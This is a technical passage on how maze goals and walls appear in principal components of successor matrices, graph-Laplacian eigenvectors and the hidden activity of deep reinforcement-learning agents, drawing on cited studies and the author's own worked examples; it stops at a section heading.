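The entry $M(s,s')$ of the successor matrix is the expected number of visits to $s'$ by an agent starting in $s$, with later visits discounted. *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017) explains that the value of a cell is $V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')R(s')$. If each visit to a goal cell $g$ earns 1 and nothing else earns anything, the values are column $g$ of $M$. The matrix therefore contains the values for every possible goal, one goal per column, for an agent that keeps wandering regardless of where the goal is.

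The graph Laplacian describes the same maze as a network. Let $W(s,s')$ be 1 if the agent can step between two cells and 0 if it can't, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of row sums of $W$, which here count each cell's open neighbours. The Laplacian is $L=D-W$. Mahadevan and Maggioni (2007), in *Proto-value Functions*, give the identity that explains its use. For any function $f$ that assigns a number to each cell,

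$$f^{\top}Lf=\sum_{\text{links }u\sim v}W(u,v)\,\big(f(u)-f(v)\big)^2.$$

An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue is thus a pattern that changes little between connected cells. The smallest eigenvalue is 0 and belongs to the constant pattern. The next smallest belongs to the slowest non-constant pattern, the one a random walk takes longest to even out.

The two matrices share their eigenvectors if the walk is symmetric. Suppose the agent picks one of four directions at random and stays where it is when it bumps into a wall. Then $T=I-L/4$. If $L\phi=\lambda\phi$, it follows that $T\phi=(1-\lambda/4)\phi$, that each power of $T$ multiplies $\phi$ by the same power of $1-\lambda/4$, and that

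$$M\phi=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\lambda/4)}\,\phi.$$

The smallest eigenvalues of the Laplacian become the largest eigenvalues of $M$. An earlier paper, *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* by Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, makes this argument for an agent that moves to each open neighbour with equal probability and never stays put. $T$ is then not symmetric, and its eigenvectors match those of a normalised Laplacian, $D^{-1/2}LD^{-1/2}$, after each entry is rescaled by the square root of the cell's number of neighbours.

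With $T=I-L/4$, every row of $M$ has the same sum, so centring $M$ removes the constant eigenvector and leaves the others unchanged. The principal components of $M$ are therefore the non-constant eigenvectors of the Laplacian $L$, and their variances are proportional to the squares of the corresponding eigenvalues of $M$ (own derivation).

### Four cells and a door

Take four cells in a row. The outer two links have weight 1 and the middle link has weight $w$. With $w=1$ the row is an open corridor, and with $w=0.1$ the middle link is a door that lets the agent through on one attempt in ten. The Laplacian is

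$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1+w&-w&0\\0&-w&1+w&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The row is its own mirror image, so it makes sense to look for an eigenvector of the form $(1,b,-b,-1)$. The first row of $L$ gives $1-b=\lambda$, and the second gives $-1+(1+2w)b=\lambda b$. Substituting $b=1-\lambda$ into the second equation yields $\lambda^2-2(1+w)\lambda+2w=0$, whose smaller root is

$$\lambda=1+w-\sqrt{1+w^2}.$$

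With a discount factor of 0.95, the results are as follows (own arithmetic, as for all the small mazes below):

| | Open corridor, $w=1$ | Narrow door, $w=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest non-constant eigenvector | (1, 0.41, −0.41, −1) | (1, 0.90, −0.90, −1) |
| Its eigenvalue in $L$ | 0.59 | 0.095 |
| Its eigenvalue in $M$ | 5.3 | 13.8 |
| Its share of the variance of $M$ | 85% | 96% |

In the open corridor, PC1 changes gradually from one end to the other. With the door, it is almost a step, and the four cells form two tight pairs in the plot. The step appears because, by the identity for $f^{\top}Lf$, a change across the door counts only a tenth as much as an equal change across another link, so nearly all of the change in the slowest pattern occurs at the door.

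The door doesn't affect every component. The pattern (1, −1, −1, 1) has eigenvalue 2 in $L$ for any $w$, because it takes the same value on both sides of the door. This pattern is the corridor's arch, and in a plot of $M$ it shrinks relative to PC1 only because PC1 gains variance.

The discount factor determines how much of this is visible. Stachenfeld and colleagues point out in the 2017 paper that the eigenvectors of $M$ don't depend on $\gamma$, but the eigenvalues do. With $\gamma=0.5$, the door raises the eigenvalue of the slowest pattern only from 1.74 to 1.95, and its share of the variance from 51% to 52%. PC1 is still step-shaped, but the predictions of an agent that looks only one or two moves ahead barely reflect which cells lie on the other side.

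In the row of four, the left–right pattern comes first with or without the door, but in a larger maze a wall can change the order. In an open room four cells wide and six high, again with $\gamma=0.95$, the slowest pattern runs from top to bottom and has the eigenvalue 8.8 in $M$. The left–right pattern comes second with 5.3. Adding a wall between the second and third columns, with an opening in one of the six rows, leaves the top–bottom pattern at 8.8 because its values are equal on both sides of the wall. The left–right contrast can be represented by a function $f$ that is 1 in the left half and −1 in the right half. It changes only at the opening, so $f^{\top}Lf=4$. Dividing by the sum of its squares, 24, gives 0.167, which is an upper bound on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $L$. The corresponding eigenvalue in $M$ is then at least 11.2, which puts the contrast between the two halves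 in PC1.

### Rooms and doorways in larger mazes

Mahadevan and Maggioni call the eigenvectors of the Laplacian "proto-value functions" because an agent can build its value functions as weighted sums of them. They wanted to replace features based on a cell's coordinates, which treat two cells on opposite sides of a wall as neighbours even when their values differ widely. Their agent first moves at random, then builds a graph of those moves, computes the graph's smoothest eigenvectors, and learns the weights that fit the task.

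The test used a 10×10 grid with 57 accessible cells, divided into two rooms with a single doorway. The second eigenvector, computed from 3,463 recorded moves, is negative everywhere in the first room and positive in the second. The third varies within only one of the rooms. About 20 eigenvectors for each action were enough for near-optimal behaviour. The graph contains no reward, so the split between the rooms comes from the walls and the walk, and the same eigenvectors would work for a goal anywhere in the maze.

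A theorem in the same paper, taken from the mathematician Fan Chung, relates this split to bottlenecks in general. Cut a maze into two parts and divide the link weight across the cut by the total link weight of the cells in the smaller part. The lowest ratio that any cut achieves is the Cheeger constant $h$. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ of the normalised Laplacian then satisfies

$$2h\geq\lambda_1>\tfrac{1}{2}h^2.$$

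For the row of four with $w=0.1$, the best cut goes through the door and gives $h=0.1/2.1\approx0.048$. The theorem places $\lambda_1$ between 0.001 and 0.095, and the true value is 0.091. A bottleneck therefore guarantees a slow pattern, but a small eigenvalue alone is poor evidence of a narrow door, because the lower bound is very loose and a long open corridor also has a small eigenvalue.

*A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2017) turns each eigenvector $e$ into a skill called an eigenoption. The agent earns an artificial reward of $e(s')-e(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$, so it learns to move towards states where $e$ is higher, and it stops when it can't increase $e$ any further. In a maze of four rooms, the first eigenoptions took the agent into individual rooms, and only the fifth ended at a doorway. The row of four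 shows why, since its eigenvector is steepest at the door but peaks in the end cell, furthest from the door. In a plot of states, doorway cells should therefore lie in the gap between two clusters, not at the tip of an axis.

Machado and colleagues also found that skills leading only to doorways slowed random exploration, since the agent kept moving between rooms and rarely reached the corners. Eigenoptions helped only once the agent had enough of them. Some later work keeps only the second eigenvector. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview, describes the resulting skill as a covering option, which reduces the time a random agent needs to visit every cell.

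Machado and colleagues also obtain these eigenvectors without building the Laplacian, using a method that amounts to a PCA of moves. Each row of a table $B$ represents one move, with −1 in the column of the cell the agent leaves and 1 in the column of the cell it enters. If every possible move appears once, then $B^{\top}B=2L$. The smooth patterns that come first in a PCA of $M$ come last here, because they change little in a single move and so have little variance in a table of moves.

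Slow feature analysis applies the same idea to sensory data. It rescales the data to equal variance in every direction, subtracts each time step from the next, runs PCA on the differences and keeps the components with the least variance. Lange, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Brain-Inspired Representations Improve RL Performance on Visual Navigation Tasks*, applied a layered, nonlinear version to 80,000 camera images from an agent wandering through simulated rooms. In a maze of four rooms with differently coloured walls, one of the slow features stayed roughly constant inside each room. Most of the variance in a camera image has little to do with which room the camera is in. Ordinary PCA of the images gave 32 components that captured 91% of the variance, but only a few of them carried recognisable information about location, and those were noisier than the slow features.

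The walls also did not show up when the rooms looked alike. In another maze, two rooms had the same wall textures, and the slow features were the same in both. Features computed from single images cannot separate identical rooms, but a table of values or visits separates them from the start because it has a different column for each cell of the maze. Rats seem to map similar rooms the same way at first and gradually learn to tell them apart. In recordings that Stachenfeld and colleagues discuss in the 2017 paper, grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, initially had the same pattern in two compartments, and the patterns became different over several days of exploration.

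That paper proposes that the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, stores something like $M$. Each place cell, a neuron that fires in a particular location, corresponds to one column, and grid cells correspond to eigenvectors. Because a column of $M$ drops sharply at a barrier, the proposal predicts that place fields will be distorted around barriers, as recorded ones are. In a hairpin maze, whose walls fold one long track into parallel arms, *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* finds slow eigenvectors that look like waves along a straight corridor, folded to fit the arms. A plot of such a maze should therefore show the same arch as a corridor, with points ordered by distance along the track.

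These comparisons mostly match the shapes of simulated and recorded patterns, which is weaker evidence than a numerical fit. The model also gets some shapes wrong. For example, it predicts larger place fields near a reward, but fields recorded from rats in a ring-shaped pool were about the same size everywhere. The mathematical claim about walls doesn't depend on these biological comparisons. When Stachenfeld and colleagues cleaned up a noisy estimate of $M$ in a maze with several compartments, the slow eigenvectors worked better than plain sine and cosine waves, which smooth across the walls. So the Fourier modes that Park derives for grids without edges are a poor guide to the components of a maze divided into rooms.

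### When the agent heads for a goal

Unlike a random walker, a trained agent follows a different policy for each goal, so no single matrix $T$ generates all the columns of its value table, and the table is not $M$. How much of the result still holds depends on how much the walls lengthen the agent's routes.

In the row of four, an agent heading for a goal on the other side of the door tries the door until it gets through, which takes ten attempts on average. If the table holds minus the expected number of steps to each goal, its PC1 loadings are again proportional to (1, 0.90, −0.90, −1), because there is only one route and both agents have to get through the same door.

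An ordinary doorway is different, because an agent that knows where it is can walk straight through. In the room of 4×6 cells, an average trip between the left and right halves takes 3.9 steps without a wall. A wall with an opening in the third row raises this to 5.0 steps, and moving the opening to the top row raises it to 7.0. The bound of 11.2 for the random walker is the same for both openings, because it depends only on the wall having one opening. A strong room component in $M$ therefore does not guarantee an equally strong one in a trained agent's values.

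A small wall may have almost no effect on the components. In a 3×3 grid, a wall in the centre lengthens the shortest route for only two of the 28 pairs of remaining cells: the middles of the top and bottom edges, and the middles of the left and right edges. A wall in the middle of an edge lengthens only the route between the two corners beside it, and a wall in a corner lengthens none. An agent could have learned exactly where a corner wall is and still give every other cell the same value as it would without the wall.

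Policies that favour one direction cause a further problem. Mahadevan and Maggioni use a random walk as a substitute partly because a policy's transition matrix need not be symmetric and can then have complex eigenvalues. An extreme case is an agent that always steps right along a corridor until the episode ends in the last cell. It never revisits a cell or visits those to its left, so $M$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros below it. All the eigenvalues of $M$ are then 1 and it has only one eigenvector, so there is no ranking of eigenvectors for a wall to change. PCA of $M$ still produces components, because it uses $M^{\top}M$ after centring, but they are no longer eigenvectors of the Laplacian. In less extreme cases, Stachenfeld and colleagues find that the columns of $M$ skew against the direction of travel, because an animal that always arrives from the left can predict its arrival long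 before it gets there.

### Walls that move from task to task

When the wall's position varies, the number of ways it can vary matters as much as the size of its effect. Neighbouring goals produce similar values in nearly all cells, so two or three components can hold most of the variance due to goals. A wall usually changes the values of only those cells whose routes it blocks, and two walls may have no such routes in common. In the 3×3 grid, only five wall positions lengthen any route, and no two of them lengthen the same one.

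A wall's effect on a Q-matrix is even more local. When a wall stands in a cell, every move into that cell becomes a bump, which Wieczorek and colleagues penalize by 0.5. Each pair of cell and action leads into only one cell, so walls in different cells cause bumps in different entries. The filler values for the wall's own cell are also in different columns for each wall.

Detour experiments also support the idea that walls have local effects. Stachenfeld and colleagues simulated a maze in which a new barrier forces a rat to take a longer route. The columns of $M$ changed most for locations near the blocked path, matching earlier recordings from rats. The researchers attribute the locality to discounting, so a wall's effect would reach further with $\gamma$ closer to 1.

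Suppose there are $m$ possible walls and wall $j$ adds a pattern $d_j$ to a task's row. If the patterns are equally strong and at right angles to each other, all pairs of walls are equally far apart, so no direction separates them better than any other. After centring, PCA gives $m-1$ components that each hold $1/(m-1)$ of the variance due to walls. Goals behave the same way when the discount factor is close to zero.

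An overlap that is the same for every pair of walls doesn't concentrate the variance. For example, if every wall lowers all values by the same amount, centring removes this shared reduction. If some tasks have no wall, the reduction reappears as a separate component, but that component shows only whether a task has a wall, not where it is.

The even spread can keep walls out of a plot of the first two components. For example, the nine goals of the 3×3 grid have components that hold 42.9%, 42.9%, 9.5% and 4.8% of the variance due to goals. This example combines them with eight wall positions of the kind just described, assumes that the two effects add, and ignores the fact that a wall cannot stand on a goal. If goals and walls each contribute half of the total variance, PC1 and PC2 hold 21.4% each and reflect only goal position. Walls fill the next seven components, with 7.1% each. A plot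 of PC1 and PC2 then shows a perfect map of the goals and no trace of the walls, although walls account for half of the variance. Walls would appear in PC1 only if they contributed more than three times as much variance as the goals.

The seven wall components also have equal variance, so each will typically mix several wall positions. Adding the variance of all seven gives a more stable measure of how strongly the table depends on walls than looking for one component that represents "the wall".

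In real mazes, a wall's effect depends on where the goal is, so the effects of goals and walls don't simply add up. A wall in the middle of the top edge of the 3×3 grid lowers the value of the top left corner when the goal is in the top right, and the value of the top right corner when the goal is in the top left. For the other goals, it changes no routes. Averaging over goals therefore weakens the wall's pattern, and the goal-dependent part takes up directions beyond the $m-1$.

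The variance due to walls is sometimes concentrated in a few components. If a door is either open or shut, $m$ is 2 and a single direction separates the two cases, apart from differences that depend on the goal. If one wall blocks the only short route through a maze and the others hardly matter, the leading wall component will mostly reflect whether that wall is present.

Wall positions can form an arch when plotted on the first two components. Suppose a corridor has five cells, with the goal in cell 1, a reward of 1 for reaching it and almost no discounting. A wall in one of cells 2 to 5 cuts off everything behind it. The open cells on the goal's side have values close to 1, and the cut-off cells have values of 0, as does the wall itself if the analyst stores 0 there. Moving the wall by one cell changes a single entry, so rows differ more the further apart their walls are. PCA then gives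 three components with 68%, 20% and 12% of the variance, whereas four walls with unrelated effects would give three components with 33% each. The first component orders the walls along the corridor, and the second separates the two middle positions from the two outer ones.

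## Components of hidden activity in deep agents

A deep agent chooses its actions with a neural network of several layers. A table of values has an entry for every cell, even those the agent never visits, but hidden activity exists only for inputs the network has processed. The principal components of this activity therefore depend on which layer, moments and routes the researcher recorded, as well as on what the agent learned.

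### Which layer to record

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an invisible target in the top right corner of a square arena. The agent senses the distance and colour of the surrounding walls along twelve sight lines. A pink wall blocks a shortcut to the target in some episodes and is missing in others. Each layer of the network has 64 units. After a shared part, the network splits into an actor branch, which picks the action, and a critic branch, which predicts future reward.

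Liu and Borisyuk recorded the last shared layer because it serves as the agent's memory and feeds both branches. The layer is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which carries activity over from one time step to the next and uses learned gates to set how much it keeps.

The information that the last hidden layer must represent depends on what the network outputs. In a network that computes Q-values, each Q-value is usually a weighted sum of the activity in that layer, plus a constant, so any difference between the Q-values of two states must show up there. The last layer of an actor branch does not have to represent the overall value of a state, because adding the same amount to the output for every action leaves the policy unchanged. In both cases, the required pattern need not be the first principal component, because a pattern with little variance can still have large weights in the next layer.

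### Lingering at the goal

Suppose the agent spends a fraction $p_s$ of the recorded steps in state $s$, where its activity has mean $\mu_s$ and covariance $C_s$. Pooling all the steps gives the covariance matrix

$$S=\sum_s p_s(\mu_s-\bar\mu)(\mu_s-\bar\mu)^{\top}+\sum_s p_s C_s,\qquad \bar\mu=\sum_s p_s\mu_s.$$

The first sum contains the differences between states. The second contains the variation within a state, which can arise when the agent reaches that state by different routes. Both depend on $p_s$, so the same network can have different components when the agent takes different routes.

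A small example shows how large the effect can be. Take a maze of ten cells and a network of ten hidden units, each with activity 1 when the agent is in that unit's cell and 0 otherwise. Nothing about the goal cell's unit is special. Let the agent spend some share of the recording at the goal and divide the rest equally among the other nine cells (own arithmetic, as for the other worked examples below):

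| Share of steps at the goal | Component separating the goal from the rest | Each of the other eight components |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 38.5% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 52.9% | 5.9% |

If the agent spends equal time in every cell, all nine components explain the same amount of variance. If it spends half of the recording at the goal, PC1 becomes a "goal component", although the network represents the goal like any other cell.

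This happens even if the agent doesn't wait at the goal. In a corridor of ten cells with the goal at the right end, an agent that starts once from each of the other nine cells and walks straight to the goal produces 54 recorded steps. The goal and the two cells before it account for 26 of them because the routes overlap near the goal.

One remedy is to record a random walk. The random walker from the discussion of the graph Laplacian, which stays in place when it bumps into a wall, visits all connected cells equally often in the long run. Lange and colleagues collected their camera images with a random policy and regular resets because their method needs examples of every combination of location and heading. For a network without memory, the researcher can also present each state exactly once. This is harder with a recurrent network, because its activity in a cell depends on the path the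 agent took to get there.

### Pooled steps, state averages and task averages

Liu and Borisyuk analysed their recordings in two ways. They first ran each agent through 100 episodes, half of them with the shortcut open, from the same 50 starting positions each time. They pooled all the time steps, each a row of 64 numbers, and reduced the rows to two dimensions with UMAP rather than PCA. In well-trained agents, steps on the way to the shortcut were often separated from steps on the way to the longer entrance, even when the agent's positions were similar, so the activity contained information about the route ahead.

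They also mapped each unit's average activity across the arena. For each point on a 30×30 grid, they averaged the unit's activity over all time steps, giving more weight to steps when the agent was closer to that point. Clustering these maps with k-means, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups, gave patterns centred on the corridor at the top of the arena, on its entrance and on the target's corner. The patterns came in pairs of opposite sign. PCA of the maps would probably merge each pair into one component, since units with opposite patterns get scores of opposite sign. The target never moved, so a pattern in its corner may reflect either the target or the corner.

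Averaging hidden activity by place discards information about the agent's route. If the activity at a cell is $\mu+\delta$ before the agent takes the shortcut and $\mu-\delta$ before it takes the long way, and both happen equally often, the average is $\mu$. Averaging also removes the extra weight of cells where the agent lingers, provided that each cell gets one row. But a cell with two visits then counts as much as a cell with two thousand, so noise in rarely visited cells can end up in the leading components.

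Averaging hidden activity over all the steps of a task gives one row per task, but these rows can differ between goals even when the activity carries no information about the goal beyond the agent's position. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a five-cell corridor, and a hidden unit's activity equals the number of the cell the agent is in. When the goal is in cell 1, the agent passes through cells 3, 2 and 1, and the unit's average is 2. When the goal is in cell 5, the average is 4. Averaging over the same cells in both tasks would remove this difference.

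Comparing agents at different stages of training is also difficult because a change in behaviour changes the inputs. Liu and Borisyuk therefore copied the action sequence of one agent, which used the shortcut about 60% of the time, and recorded every other agent's activity along those routes. The activity for the two routes still moved further apart with training, so different inputs did not explain all of the change. However, Liu and Borisyuk warn that controlling the inputs in this way can weaken or hide a representation.

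Some units' maps differed strongly between episodes in which the movable wall closed the shortcut and episodes in which the shortcut was open. Agents that used the shortcut more reliably ended up with larger differences. Part of this difference comes directly from the input, because the pink wall is visible only when the shortcut is closed. The route result is more convincing in this respect because it held when the analysis included only episodes with the shortcut open.

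### What the input already displays

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied an agent trained on mazes from Procgen, a collection of procedurally generated games. The agent is a mouse that has to reach a piece of cheese. It receives a 64×64-pixel colour image of the whole maze, so the walls are already in the data before the network processes it. The network has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image and produce a stack of filtered images called channels.

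In the first layer, Trim and Grayston found channels that respond to walls, paths or corners. The walls were already visible in the input, where the pixels fall into four colour clusters. The filters detect edges in a small patch, and Trim and Grayston remark that a person could easily write such filters by hand. The result shows that wall information reaches the network, but it doesn't show that the network computes where the walls allow the agent to go.

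They also treated each pixel as a data point and each channel as a column, so rare objects contribute little variance. Suppose half of the 4,096 pixels are wall and half are floor, and the cheese covers nine pixels. The cheese would have to lie almost 11 times as far from the other pixels, in channel values, as wall lies from floor for the two contrasts to have equal variance. When Trim and Grayston compared PCA views of corner and mouse pixels, the corner pixels formed tight clusters and the mouse pixels scattered widely. They leave open whether this is because the network treats the mouse differently or because the maze has far more corner pixels.

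In the early layers, no single channel was active only at the cheese. Clustering on all channels of the first layer did pick out the cheese pixels, so a combination of channels represented the goal. Trim and Grayston suggest that the agent may have learned to ignore the cheese because it was always in a similar place during training, or that low resolution may explain the result. The cheese-location channels that other researchers have studied are deeper in the network.

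How much of the wall structure comes from the input also depends on which recordings the analyst pools. When mazes are seen from above, the wall pixels vary across many mazes and account for much of the variance in the input, but they never change within a single maze, so centring removes them. If the pictures for two cells on either side of a wall are nearly the same, but the cells still lie far apart in a plot of hidden activity, the network has computed that difference.

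Besides their slow features, Lange and colleagues examined the PCA of raw images and the PCA of the 512 outputs of a standard convolutional network trained together with the agent. In both cases, only a few noisy components varied with the agent's location. A linear regression could recover the agent's heading from the components of the raw images but hardly anything from the network's features, so the network had lost information that the images contained. The researchers had removed the target from the rooms before recording, so no component could show the goal.

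The agent with this network also navigated poorly, taking an average of 187 steps to reach the target in the maze of four coloured rooms, compared with 231 for random movement and 53 for the best possible behaviour. Its components are therefore weak evidence about what a skilled navigator represents.

### A ring in a recurrent network

An agent that sees only its immediate surroundings has to remember the rest of the maze, so its input reveals much less. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a 128-unit GRU on 10×10 mazes with obstacles in about 30% of the cells. The agent sees the 3×3 block of cells around it. Each time it reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its hidden activity intact, so it can find a shorter route on the next attempt. An evolutionary algorithm found the weights by testing many mutated copies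 of the network on random mazes. The trained agent reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 unseen mazes.

Li and Liu looked for stable cycles rather than recording ordinary routes, which include exploration and detours. In a stable cycle, both the agent's position and its hidden activity return to almost the same values after a fixed number of steps. To test a cycle's stability, they disturbed the activity slightly and measured whether the disturbance died out. They also disconnected the network from the maze, started it from random activity, and repeatedly fed it a fixed sequence of observations, keeping only the runs whose actions matched the original route.

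PCA of this activity often produced a ring in the first two or three components. Points for the same direction lay close together on the ring, and inner and outer bands sometimes corresponded to different distances from the goal. Of the recent cases, this is the clearest report of goal-related variables in the leading components. Li and Liu do not report how much variance the plotted components explain, so the ring could account for most of the activity's variance or little of it.

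The shape comes partly from the sampling. A cycle ends where it began, so its points form a closed curve in any projection. A network in which disturbances die out will also settle into a repeating pattern when its input repeats. The order of the colours around the ring is more informative than the ring itself, but a similar order can arise without a network. Li and Liu turned each path into a 21×21-pixel greyscale "ridge image" in which brightness falls off with distance from the path. PCA of these images alone gave a similar ring ordered by direction. Paths that point in neighbouring directions overlap more, and the directions form a circle, much like the goals in a ring-shaped maze.

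Li and Liu caution that the rings in the plot are "two-dimensional abstractions" that do not confirm whether the full activity space lines up with spatial features, and that strong differences in direction can overshadow finer properties of a path. To compare the full hidden activity with the ridge images, they used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds pairs of weighted sums, one from each, that correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was above 0.8 for each of the first ten pairs.

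The evidence on walls also comes from CCA rather than PCA. Li and Liu report that image regions related to obstacle positions matched patterns in the hidden activity. But a ridge image shows only the path, so it reflects obstacles only in how the path bends around them. In one control network, they fixed some of the activity to produce the right actions and randomised the rest. The network's activity still correlated strongly with the paths on the first few CCA pairs before the correlation dropped off, so those pairs may reflect little more than the actions taken.

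Li and Liu also changed the hidden activity. Normally, most runs needed around 250 steps to settle on a successful route. When the researchers inserted the activity from the best route, the most common number fell to around 50, and it stayed there when they randomised the remaining dimensions. They had mostly used CCA to choose which dimensions to insert, so the experiment supports what CCA found but doesn't directly test the two or three directions in the PCA plot.

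### Position and plans in ForageWorld

Another way to study a recurrent agent is to look for a chosen variable directly. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, describe agents in ForageWorld, a 96×96 grid where an agent has to find food and water and avoid predators. The agent sees only the area around it. Food patches run out and slowly refill, so there is no single goal. When the agent dies, it starts again in a new arena. The network is a GRU trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly to make actions with better results more likely.

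The reported evidence comes from regressions of single units on the agent's position and from decoders, which are models trained to predict a variable from the hidden activity. A decoder predicted the agent's position 50 to 100 steps later with high accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign of implicit planning, since the agent was not trained to predict the future. But when an agent walks directly to a known food patch, its path is fairly predictable from its current position and direction of movement. To show planning, the decoder has to predict better than one given only that information.

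The hidden activity unsurprisingly contains the agent's current position, because the researchers trained the network to report it relative to the centre of the arena. Position therefore means the same thing in every arena, while the food is in different places in each one. In a PCA of steps pooled over arenas, a component for position could survive, but a pattern tied to one arena's food patches would mostly average out. Looking for goals in such data requires variables measured relative to the agent, such as the direction and distance of the next patch.

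### A map that forms as the context grows

The transformer that Fang and Rajan trained on grids and branching mazes allows much tighter control over what the agent has experienced. Its weights stay fixed in a new maze. It receives a context, which lists the states, actions and rewards from an exploratory walk, followed by a query state, and it outputs the best action in that state. The researchers can therefore keep the context the same and query one cell after another. Each queried cell gives one row of 512 numbers per layer. Every row has the same history behind it, and lingering in a cell does not add rows for that cell.

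With a context of one move, PCA of these rows showed no spatial order. With 250 moves, the first two components resembled the layout of the 5×5 grid in detail. In the tree mazes, the leading components with a long context formed a forked shape that roughly followed the main branches but not the exact position of every cell.

Fang and Rajan used kernel alignment to compare the similarity of hidden activity between cells with a table $K=\gamma^{D}$, where $D$ contains the number of steps between every two cells. Alignment rose with context length and, for the grid, was consistently highest in the second of the three layers. $K$ is also the table of discounted values when reaching the goal earns 1 and steps earn 0, so the earlier results about goal maps also apply to it.

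For the grid, Fang and Rajan set $\gamma$ to 0.8, the value that gave the best alignment overall. If the alignment were perfect, the two leading components would each explain 24% of the variance, and the plot would show a slightly bulging 5×5 grid (own arithmetic). If activity differed equally between all 25 cells, two components would together explain only 8.3%. Fang and Rajan show their plots without shares of variance, but a map in this task can be recognisable without a share near 100%, since more than half of the variance could lie outside the plot even in the ideal case.

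The input could have supplied some of the map, because each cell's code consists of ten random numbers and neighbouring cells have similar codes. Two observations suggest that the network does more than pass this similarity on. When the context was short, the codes were equally similar but no map appeared. Fang and Rajan also trained a version of the tree-maze agent with unrelated codes, and its first layer still roughly separated the two main branches, though the forked shape was less clear. The layout there can only have come from the moves in the context.

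The goal was much less prominent than the layout. When the researchers set all rewards in the context to zero, the map of the grid hardly changed. With the rewards present, the goal cell sometimes lay farther from the other cells. When they pooled 50 grids with different codes and goals into one PCA, cells in the same position lined up across grids in the second and third layers, and so did the goal cells. This is some evidence that the leading components carry a goal signal, but it does not show how the agent finds its way to the goal.

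Fang and Rajan used linear decoders. By the second layer, a decoder could recover the queried cell's coordinates with an error of less than one cell, as well as the angle from that cell to the goal. They conclude that the agent places cells on a flat map, works out the angle and moves in that direction. This fits the finding that the agent chose the shortest path in over 60% of tests after seeing only a roundabout route. In the tree mazes, a decoder could recover the value of a state only within two or three steps of the goal, but the stored moves did encode whether they lay on the path between the root and the goal.

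### Values or actions

The training objective also affects which states have similar activity. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared PPO with DQN, a method that trains a network to estimate Q-values. Both networks had two convolutional and two fully connected layers before the output. Both learned to solve a labyrinth, shown from above, in which the agent has to choose correctly between two branches six times.

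The researchers recorded the activity for every state, subtracted the mean and computed the cosine similarity of pairs of states. They were interested in two kinds of pairs. In a policy-symmetric pair, the best action is the same in both states. In an MDP-symmetric pair, a symmetry $g$ of the task turns one state into the other while preserving all transitions and rewards:

$$P(s'|s,a)=P(gs'|gs,ga),\qquad r(s,a)=r(gs,ga).$$

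A 2×2 grid with the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right is symmetric about the diagonal from start to goal. Reflecting the grid across this diagonal swaps the other two cells and swaps "up" with "right". These two cells have the same value, but the best action is "right" in the top-left cell and "up" in the bottom-right cell.

In the DQN network, pairs of MDP-symmetric states had similar activity and pairs of policy-symmetric states did not. In the PPO network it was the other way round. The two kinds of pairs overlap too little to explain these results. MDP-symmetric pairs make up 2.4% of all state pairs and policy-symmetric pairs make up 30%, but only 5% of the policy-symmetric pairs are also MDP-symmetric.

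DQN and PPO differ in their training data as well as their objectives. DQN learns from stored past experience, while PPO learns from experience collected with its current policy. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a third agent in a smaller labyrinth, using a version of SARSA that learns values from current experience. Its activity resembled that of DQN, which suggests that the objective is the main cause of the difference. The same contrast appeared in a pole-balancing task and in Pong, but the MDP symmetry was weaker there, especially in Pong.

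These results come from similarities rather than PCA, but the two are closely related. If all the centred rows have the same length, the eigenvectors of the table of cosines are the PCA scores up to scale. However, an average over pairs combines all the components, so it does not show whether a symmetry appears in PC1 or only in a much later component.

The proportions of pairs suggest how well a plot could represent each kind of grouping. If states in the same group had identical activity and all groups were equally large, having 30% of pairs in the same group would imply about three groups, which two components could separate. Having 2.4% would imply about 42 groups, which could span up to 41 components (own arithmetic). A plot of the PPO agent's activity is therefore more likely to show a few clusters, one for each action, each containing cells both near the goal and far from it. In the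 DQN agent, the leading components could still order states by their distance from the goal, because states with similar values may have similar activity even when no symmetry relates them.

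## Colouring a projection and testing what the colours suggest

PCA computes the scores from the table alone, so goals and walls appear in a plot only when the analyst colours the points to show them. Without colours, the components are consistent with many different structures in the data. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with three data sets that share the same principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a set of separate clusters and the outline of a dinosaur.

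### Choosing variables and colours

It helps to list the variables before looking at the plot. A variable that comes to mind because of a pattern will tend to fit that pattern, and nobody can say afterwards how many others would have seemed just as natural. For maze tasks the list is short:

| Variable | Colours |
|---|---|
| Column and row of the goal | two-dimensional map, for example more red to the right and more blue towards the top |
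| Cell of the wall | the same two-dimensional map, with grey for "no wall" |
| Steps from start to goal | one hue, light to dark |
| First action | one distinct hue per action |
| Value of the start cell | one hue, light to dark |
| Step within the episode (plots of moments only) | one hue, light to dark |

A two-dimensional colour map gives neighbouring cells similar colours, so if a plot preserves the maze's layout, its colours blend smoothly in both directions. Fifteen unrelated hues for fifteen walls would hide this order, and few readers can tell fifteen hues apart. Actions have no natural order, so distinct hues suit them.

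The analyst then draws the same points once for each variable, changing only the colours. Both axes should use the same scale, because stretching PC2 to fill a square panel can make 15% of the variance look as important as 83%. Drawing the points in random order keeps one group from covering another.

Plotting only two components is rarely enough. A five-number message has up to five components, which give up to ten pairs to plot, and these fit on one page as small panels. For larger tables, it is easier to plot the scores on each of the first ten components against each variable, such as the goal's column, and these plots don't need colours.

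### One gradient, two labels

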